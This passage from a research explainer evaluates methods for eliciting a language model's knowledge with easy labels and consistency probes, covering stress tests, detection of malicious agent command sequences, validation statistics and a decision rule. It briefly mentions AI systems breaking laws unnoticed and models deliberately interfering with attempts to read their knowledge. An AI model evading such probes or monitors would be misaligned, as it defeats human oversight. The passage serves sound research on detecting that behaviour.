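The true texts and the false texts then have the same average score, which is just the probe's offset b before squashing. Cross-entropy is convex, so a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. For the two groups together, this gives

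average loss ≥ ½ [ln(1 + e⁻ᵇ) + ln(1 + eᵇ)] ≥ ln 2

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text already achieves a loss of ln 2, so training does not push the probe toward a better direction. With a training set of this kind, the supervised probe's performance is no longer a real upper bound.

Like CCS, the principal component surprisingly did badly with all-correct training sets but not with all-incorrect ones. The argument about cross-entropy doesn't strictly cover either method, because the confidence term in CCS isn't convex and the principal component captures variation rather than a difference between averages.

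That doesn't explain the asymmetry. Incorrect solutions may vary more in how wrong they look, from a small slip to obvious nonsense, while correct solutions are more alike. A set of incorrect solutions would then still contain some variation related to correctness. Nobody has tested this, and users couldn't rely on it because they wouldn't know which way their training set was imbalanced.

A more realistic version of the test used sequences of computer commands from an AI agent working on system-administration tasks. Some sequences were safe and others malicious, and each method had to rank the safe ones higher. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of each training set.

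When 99% or 100% of the items were safe, the easy-label probe on the 70B model reached an AUROC of 0.87, meaning that it ranked 13% of the pairs of a safe and a malicious sequence in the wrong order. No other method exceeded 0.75 on either model, so every combination scored at least 0.12 below that probe.

The easy-label probe had an advantage here because it didn't learn from the unbalanced training set at all. The combinations did, and this probably hurt them. If safety adds 1 to an activation for safe items and subtracts 1 for malicious ones, its variance is

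4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of malicious items. The variance is 1 in a balanced set, about 0.04 when 1% of the items are malicious, and zero when none are. The leading principal components of the training set will then mostly describe other things, and easy labels can't give weight to a direction that isn't among the candidates. Restricting a probe to directions along which the hard items vary can stop it from using tricks that work only for number comparisons. On a very unbalanced set, the same restriction can remove the concept the user wants.

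The label-free methods also did poorly on the balanced set. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to prominent features such as length, even though safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths on average. Adding a CCS loss to the easy labels would make the probe susceptible to such features when it had not been before.

The easy-label probe's success depended on the model. With the 8B model, its AUROC was only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 when the training set was balanced. The larger model may represent truth more generally, so that a direction learned from number comparisons carries over to a question about suspicious commands, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

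The dataset also has a flaw that could affect any of these scores. A weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A difference in style could therefore separate some safe sequences from the rest.

Even 0.87 is modest for finding rare failures. If the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 1% of the safe sequences would catch only about 23% of the malicious ones. If one sequence in a thousand is malicious, that cut-off would raise more than 40 false alarms for each malicious sequence it caught.

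### Questions without a correct answer

The last task partly tested whether a method could recognise when not to give a confident answer. The dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the opinions so that they contained no claims that could be objectively correct or incorrect. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in between to the opinions.

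They measured this with relative confidence. Let G be the scores on the maths solutions and P the scores on the political opinions, with averages μ_G and μ_P. Relative confidence is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

The denominator is the variance of all the scores when each group counts equally. The measure is therefore the share of the total variation that comes from differences among the maths solutions. Some invented scores show how it behaves:

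| Scores on maths solutions | Scores on political opinions | Relative confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half at +1, half at −1 | All at 0 | 100% |
| Half at +1, half at −1 | Half at +1, half at −1 | 50% |
| Half at +1, half at −1 | Half at +2, half at −2 | 20% |
| Close to +1 (variance 0.1) | Close to −1 (variance 0.1) | 5% |

In the last row, the method has learned to tell maths from politics. Relative confidence doesn't measure whether the maths scores are right, so the researchers also calculated the AUROC on the maths solutions.

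Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8, but relative confidence stayed below 60% for every label-free, easy-label and combined method. If the two groups have the same average score, a value below 60% means the scores on political opinions were at least 82% as spread out as those on maths.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated the maths solutions from the political opinions. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but classified the political opinions just as decisively. Canavan and colleagues report that it classified all the liberal answers as correct. The principal-component ensemble with easy-label weights did not rank the maths solutions especially well.

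A supervised probe did much better when the researchers gave it a target of 0.5 for the political opinions, so the activations contained enough information to tell the two kinds of item apart and to judge the maths. Neither ingredient of the combinations trains a probe to score opinions near 0.5, because every number comparison has a definite answer and the confidence term in CCS rewards decisive scores on every item.

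Easy labels might fill this gap, because people can often recognise a question without a correct answer. Researchers could add anchors such as "Chocolate tastes better than vanilla" with a target of 0.5, and leave them out of the confidence term. Canavan and colleagues gave such targets only to the ceilings, so we don't yet know whether a few easy examples would be enough. Easy examples probably wouldn't help with questions whose answers the model doesn't know, since those may look just like questions it can answer.

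### Where the combinations won and lost

The table compares the joint loss and the ensembles with the methods that use only one source. For the command sequences, it covers the training sets that were 99% or 100% safe.

| Task | Easy labels alone | Label-free methods | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths with a professor's opinion | Less accurate than without the opinion | Less accurate | Less accurate |
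| Factual accuracy of political statements | Followed political leaning | Followed political leaning, except the principal-component ensemble | Joint loss followed political leaning; principal-component ensemble did not |
| Sexual explicitness of comments | Matched toxicity at least about as well | Same, except bootstrapping | Same as easy labels alone |
| Command sequences, 70B model | AUROC 0.87 | At most 0.75 | At most 0.75 |
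| Command sequences, 8B model | AUROC 0.67 | At most 0.75 | At most 0.75 |
| Maths mixed with political opinions | Relative confidence below 60% | Below 60% | Below 60% |

The combinations clearly lost on the command sequences with the 70B model. On the comments, a distraction caused errors in the combinations but not in bootstrapping alone. The political statements are the only task where a combination avoided an error that both CCS and the easy-label probe made, but a label-free ensemble avoided it too. None of these results shows a benefit that required both sources.

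Canavan and colleagues conclude that the new methods sometimes outperform other methods, but that no technique handles all three problems reliably. They credit the ensembles, not the joint loss, with making the results more robust to some distracting features.

The joint loss may have done poorly because the probe fit the labels using features that occur only in number comparisons, or because the label weight was unsuitable.

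### How remote the easy items were

The labels may have helped so little mainly because number comparisons have very little in common with political statements, reader comments or computer commands. In a comment on the January post by Shrivastava and colleagues, Fabien Roger, a co-author of both studies, wrote that training only on easy data "doesn't work that well if there is a big enough distribution shift", meaning a difference between the easy and hard data.

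The stress tests broadly support him, but they don't show how much of the failure comes from that difference. The same number comparisons produced the 0.87 on command sequences, so remote labels can sometimes work well. And a wider range of simple statements barely changed the results in the preliminary GSM8K runs, though none of those statements came with a mistaken professor either.

Two kinds of difference between the easy and hard sets may matter. The easy set can cover a different subject, like number comparisons for a biology group. It can also lack the feature that causes trouble on the hard set, even if the subject is the same. Easy maths problems without a professor would be close to GSM8K in subject but wouldn't determine how the probe responds to professors. Number comparisons in which a professor is wrong half the time would address that distraction directly, even though their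 subject is further from GSM8K.

An experiment could vary the subject and the professor's opinion separately by training on four easy sets: number comparisons and simple word problems, each with and without the opinion. If the opinion makes the larger difference, a group should look for easy items where suspected rivals are wrong. If the subject makes the larger difference, the group should look for the hardest items its members can still label confidently.

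This plan requires knowing which distraction to include. A biology group could guess that prestige or popularity might mislead a probe, but it can't write anchors against a feature nobody has thought of. In that case, the best available protection is to vary the statements in the easy set, but the preliminary runs suggest that this is not enough when the statements are all very simple.

The theory of coherence doesn't settle the matter either. Qiu and colleagues prove that a pretrained language model gives the best worst-case guarantee among the starting points available for combining labels with coherence, but that guarantee may still be weak. If political leaning is a more natural way for a model to sort statements than accuracy, the labellings it rates as coherent will reflect that.

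### What the experiments left out

Canavan and colleagues tested only combinations that were probes. They did not fine-tune any models or test weak-to-strong methods such as the confidence loss. Reinforcement-learning methods that use labels to decide which majority votes to trust beat either source alone, but their labelled problems were either similar to the unlabelled ones or harder than typical anchors. Nobody has run comparable stress tests on these methods with easy labels, so the negative results from probes may not apply to them.

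The researchers tested only the consistency conditions used in CCS and bootstrapping. The biology group's claims might support stronger conditions. For example, if one claim implies another, the model shouldn't accept the first and reject the second. Such conditions would exclude some rivals that are consistent only in giving opposite answers to a claim and its negation, but probably not a coherent set of human beliefs.

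For unbalanced data, Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, to assign rough labels and then resampling the training set to balance them. How well this works depends mostly on the classifier's false alarm rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious and the classifier catches 80 of them. If it also flags 20% of the safe sequences, a new training set drawn half from the flagged sequences and half from the rest will be only about 2% malicious. If it flags 1% of the safe sequences, the new set will be about 22% malicious. They add that rebalancing could fail because of a prominent distraction or items without an answer.

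Some of the datasets are also artificial. Few users would mix maths solutions with political opinions, and the large difference between the two let some methods separate them by source. The study also doesn't address models that deliberately interfere with attempts to read their knowledge, which would be a harder case than any of these.

Nobody appears to have published a replication since. A later benchmark, *OpenHalDet* (2026), includes CCS among its methods for detecting false statements in a model's output, but uses labels only to choose the probe's sign. Those labels come from the benchmark's own training data, not from a separate easy set, so the comparison doesn't test whether trusted easy labels help. Its version of CCS also reads the last available layer by default, although later layers were less reliable in the quirky models.

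In the same discussion, Roger wrote that he would be "pretty excited" about such a technique if it solved 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new tests built by other people, without exploiting differences between the benchmarks and real use. He would then use it where solving 90% of the problem is enough to help. None of the combinations tested in 2026 comes close to that standard.

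## Checking the result when no hard labels exist

People most want a combined method for questions that nobody can mark, so nobody can measure its accuracy on them. Canavan and colleagues give the example of looking for AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A method that misses these systems still scores every item, and its scores can look just like those of a method that works. They call this a silent failure.

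### Why tuning needs labels

A failure can begin during training and go unnoticed. Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM on two datasets, using the original code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the blog posts by men and women, accuracy reached about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. Other researchers told them about similar problems.

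The researchers could see the peak only because they had the correct labels. Early stopping (ending the search at its best point) would have rescued the Alpaca run, but they thought it unfair to report that figure because a real user might not have a validation set good enough to find the peak.

Repeated fine-tuning on a model's own labels has the same problem. The runs that collapsed on the full training sets did so within one or two passes over the data. Labelling everything once prevents this collapse, but with small training sets and labels from zero-shot prompting, it worked significantly worse than relabelling during training. A group therefore needs labels even to choose between the two methods.

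Training loss cannot replace hard labels as a check on the result. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, report that without separate mean subtraction for the "Yes" and "No" texts, a CCS probe that only detects the final word reaches a loss of about 0.0001, while probes that track truth stay around 0.01. Choosing the random start with the lowest loss therefore selects the useless probe. To avoid this, they discard any start whose answers barely vary from item to item, which requires no labels. Without that filter, the AUROC in one case ranged from 0.43 to 0.98 depending on how they split the data.

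### What a small validation set can detect

Held-out anchors are the obvious validation set. If a method's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on k random items has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/k)

For a method that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Held-out anchors | Standard error | Range that covers 95% of measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 69–91% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 74–86% |
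| 710 | 1.5 points | 77–83% |

Fifty anchors are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, such as from 75% to 46%, which is about three times the standard error of the difference. Detecting a drop from 65% to 60% at two standard errors would take about 750 anchors, or fewer if the method made mostly the same mistakes before and after.

Researchers in semi-supervised learning have already faced this problem. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) noted that researchers often tuned their methods on validation sets several times larger than the labelled training set. Using Hoeffding's inequality, they calculated that measuring accuracy to within one point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 examples. That is the worst case, and at 80% accuracy about 6,000 would be enough. But many of the methods they compared differed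 by about a point or less.

Oliver and colleagues found that 100 validation images, a tenth the size of the labelled training set, were too few to show which method was better at reading house numbers in photographs. The differences between methods varied too much, even though comparing two methods on the same images might be expected to need far fewer labels, since hard images lower both scores together.

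*DMT* (2020), a paper on semi-supervised image recognition, gets somewhat more information from 200 validation images by scoring each one with the probability that the model gives to the correct class, instead of counting each correct answer as 1. This helps when comparing similar settings, such as neighbouring values of the label weight λ. It is riskier for comparing different concepts, because a probe that tracks something other than truth can score higher than a truth probe just by giving more extreme probabilities.

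Choosing the best of many settings by their anchor scores tends to inflate the winner's score. If a group compares 20 settings that are all 80% accurate, and their errors are unrelated, the best one will typically score about 90% on 50 anchors. The group should therefore set aside a second batch of anchors and use it only once, to score the chosen setting.

Even a perfectly precise measurement on easy items can mislead about harder ones. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often claims that two language models both accepted were false. The rate was typically below 3% for short factual statements, including number comparisons, but between 8% and 37% for the models' outputs on three harder datasets. Oliver and colleagues suggest using semi-supervised learning when the labelled items are a random sample of the unlabelled pool and there are enough of them to estimate accuracy. Anchors are chosen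 because they are easy, so they aren't a random sample, and there are often too few of them to estimate accuracy.

### Seven checks

Several checks that take little effort can each expose a different kind of failure, though no single one replaces hard labels. The checks appear here in the order a group would probably run them.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold out some anchors | Reversed signs, collapsed training, coding errors | Rivals that are right on easy items |
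| Compare the label-free, easy-label and combined answers on hard items | Errors that only some of the methods make | Errors they share |
| Rerun with different seeds | Results that depend on luck | Errors that recur in every run |
| Plant an irrelevant feature | A tendency to follow that kind of feature | Features nobody thought of planting |
| Vary the class balance | Dependence on the mix of true and false items | Rivals that survive any mix |
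| Include unanswerable items | Confidence where no answer exists | Confidence on real questions beyond the model's knowledge |
| Test on a task with known but withheld labels | Failures that the two tasks share | Failures specific to the real task |

**Held-out anchors.** The label-free method never trains on anchors, so it can be tested on all of them. The easy-label and combined methods must be tested on anchors left out of their training. Near-duplicates, such as a claim and its paraphrase, belong on the same side of the train-test split.

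When two methods disagree about a true-or-false claim, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of claims on which they disagree. If the combination and the easy-label probe disagree on only 2% of the hard claims, their accuracies differ by at most two percentage points, and it hardly matters which one you use.

Suppose instead that the two methods differ on 200 of 2,000 claims. The biology group's experts can settle only 20 of these, and the combination is right on 15. The estimated gain is 10 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. Twenty claims drawn at random from the whole hard set would include only about two on which the methods differ. However, the experts will tend to settle the easier disputes, so the estimate may not hold for the rest.

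The comparison is fair only if the group tunes both methods equally. An earlier study reported that one semi-supervised method cut errors on a standard image dataset from 35% to 12%. When Oliver and colleagues gave the baseline the same tuning budget as that method, the method cut errors only from 20% to 16%.

The group should also inspect some claims on which all the methods agree. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four systems searched company filings for numerical thresholds in debt agreements, and separate language models then read a sample of the filings in full. These models found a threshold in 138 of the 140 filings that all four systems had flagged, and in 16 of the 220 that none had flagged. The paper estimates that all four systems miss about one in eight of the filings that contain a threshold.

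A random sample of agreed claims gives an estimate of the error rate, but errors are easier to find among the least confident claims. Gorbett and colleagues found that 23% of the least confident tenth were false, compared with 10% of agreed claims overall.

Rerunning a CCS probe with different seeds would show whether its result depends on the random start, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed an experiment in which 53 people each collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI models. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was consistently wrong for everyone who asked, although they had written their own prompts. These were repeated answers from one model, not repeated training runs, but a prominent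 feature other than truth could make training runs agree on a wrong answer in the same way. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models selected nearly the same genes every time but sometimes selected none of the genes in the statistical reference.

**Planted features.** The professor's opinion from the 2026 stress tests works here, and measuring its influence takes no hard labels. The group adds a sentence in which a professor endorses or rejects each claim, chosen by coin flip, and retrains the method. Its answers should match the professor's half the time. If it follows him on a share f of the claims and ignores him on the rest, the match rate is

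(1 + f)/2

so a match rate of 60% means that it follows him on about 20% of the claims. With 1,000 claims, the standard error is only 1.6 points. The group has to add the sentence before training, because that is when a label-free method picks its feature.

**Class balance.** The group doesn't know how many of its hard claims are true, but it can change the proportion by replacing some claims with their negations. If 90% are true, negating a random half brings the proportion to 50%, and negating all of them brings it to 10%. After retraining, a good method should reverse its answers on the negated claims and keep its answers on the others. If the answers change in some other way, the method may depend on the balance or may handle negation badly, and this test can't distinguish between the two. The test also reveals little if the original set was balanced.

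One check is to score claims that have no answer, such as claims about an invented protein. These are a tougher test than opinions about politics or ice cream, which are easy to tell apart from biology, because they read like the real questions. If the invented-protein claims get scores as extreme as those on the hard claims, an extreme score isn't evidence that the model knows the answer.

**A stand-in task.** Testing the method on a task with known labels is the most informative of the seven checks, and it takes the most work. Someone outside the team withholds the labels until the team has fixed every setting, including the probe's layer and sign. In their summary of the stress tests, Canavan and colleagues recommend datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use, because benchmarks such as GSM8K would probably make a method look better than it is.

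Detecting a human simulator requires items on which people were confidently wrong. The biology group could collect claims that most specialists accepted until recent experiments refuted them, and use a base model whose training data predate those experiments. A method that reports human beliefs would label these claims true. Such claims may be rare, and the model may lack the information to do better than the specialists.

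### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Statisticians have long tried to estimate accuracy without labels from how often several classifiers agree. In the simplest version, each method is equally accurate on true and false items, and the methods make their errors independently. Let c stand for twice a method's accuracy minus 1, and let m₁₂ stand for twice the agreement rate between methods 1 and 2, minus 1. Then m₁₂ = c₁c₂, and with three methods

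c₁ = √(m₁₂ · m₁₃ / m₂₃)

Suppose methods 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of m are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so c₁ is 0.8 and method 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for method 2 and 70% for method 3. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends this kind of calculation to larger collections of classifiers.

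The square root also has a negative solution, in which each of the three methods is wrong as often as it is right in the positive one. To rule it out, someone has to assume that the methods are mostly right or check them against a few anchors. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove that this assumption is unnecessary when there are at least three possible answers and at least three models whose reliability differs from chance. The result doesn't cover true-or-false claims, and it still requires the models' errors to be independent.

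Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose three methods all track "what a person would believe", each matching it 95% of the time with independent mismatches, and that belief is right on 60% of the hard claims. Any two methods agree on 90.5% of claims, so the formula estimates each method's accuracy at 95%, when it is actually 59%. The label-free, easy-label and combined answers are especially poorly suited to this calculation because they all come from one model and the combination is built from the other two.

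Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

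10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

The method has worked in some settings. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combined agreement with logical constraints and estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points on four datasets. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had three models infer ethnicity from names in eight settings, and their agreement correlated with their accuracy at 0.94. By contrast, in *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosing students' maths mistakes agreed with one another much more than with the human reference labels.

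Agreement seems more useful for ranking than for measuring accuracy. Rozza and colleagues weighted nine small models by agreement, and the combined answers were 76.9% accurate, about the same as with weights based on correct labels. But their method's average confidence was 99.1%. A group could use agreement to decide which of several hard sets to attempt first, but shouldn't report it as accuracy.

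Negations support a more modest conclusion without assuming independence. A method that accepts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues count the pairs on which two models both do this, which gives a minimum for their shared errors. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true claim as well. The count establishes those six shared errors but misses the other four, which look like correct answers when there are no labels. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers alone can't establish a higher minimum.

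This check is weak for methods that learn to be consistent. When probes were trained on both claims of each pair, the guaranteed minimum covered only 5–39% of the shared errors on the three harder datasets. CCS and the joint loss reward consistency directly, so a lack of contradictions in their answers is only weak evidence of accuracy.

### A decision rule

No published rule turns these checks into a decision. The following one is deliberately cautious, and puts the most weight on the stand-in task because only that task has hard labels. A group should apply the first line that fits:

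1. **Withhold judgement on the whole hard set** if every method follows a planted feature, or if none is accurate enough for the intended use on the stand-in task.
2. **Use the combined labels** if the combination beats both sources on the stand-in task by at least two standard errors, does about as well as the easy-label method on held-out anchors, and stays stable across seeds, planted features and class balances. Where experts can settle disagreements on the real hard set, they should side with the combination more often than not.
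3. **Use the easy-label method alone** if the combination fails one of those tests and the easy-label method passes the stability tests and is accurate enough on the stand-in task. This is the likely outcome when the hard set is very unbalanced, as with the command sequences in the 2026 tests.
4. **Use the label-free method alone** if the easy-label method fails on anchors of a new kind, while the label-free method does well on all the anchors, is accurate enough on the stand-in task and passes the stability tests. The anchors then only choose its sign.
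5. **Withhold judgement** in all other cases.

If the group can't build a stand-in task, the second, third and fourth lines don't apply. It can still use the labels to decide which claims to investigate first, where a wrong label wastes only some of the experts' time.

A method that passes may still be unreliable on particular claims. The group should leave a claim unlabelled if its label changes between seeds, if its score is no more extreme than those of the invented proteins, or if the methods disagree about it and no expert can resolve the disagreement. It should also report how many claims it left unlabelled, because they will probably include many of the hardest.
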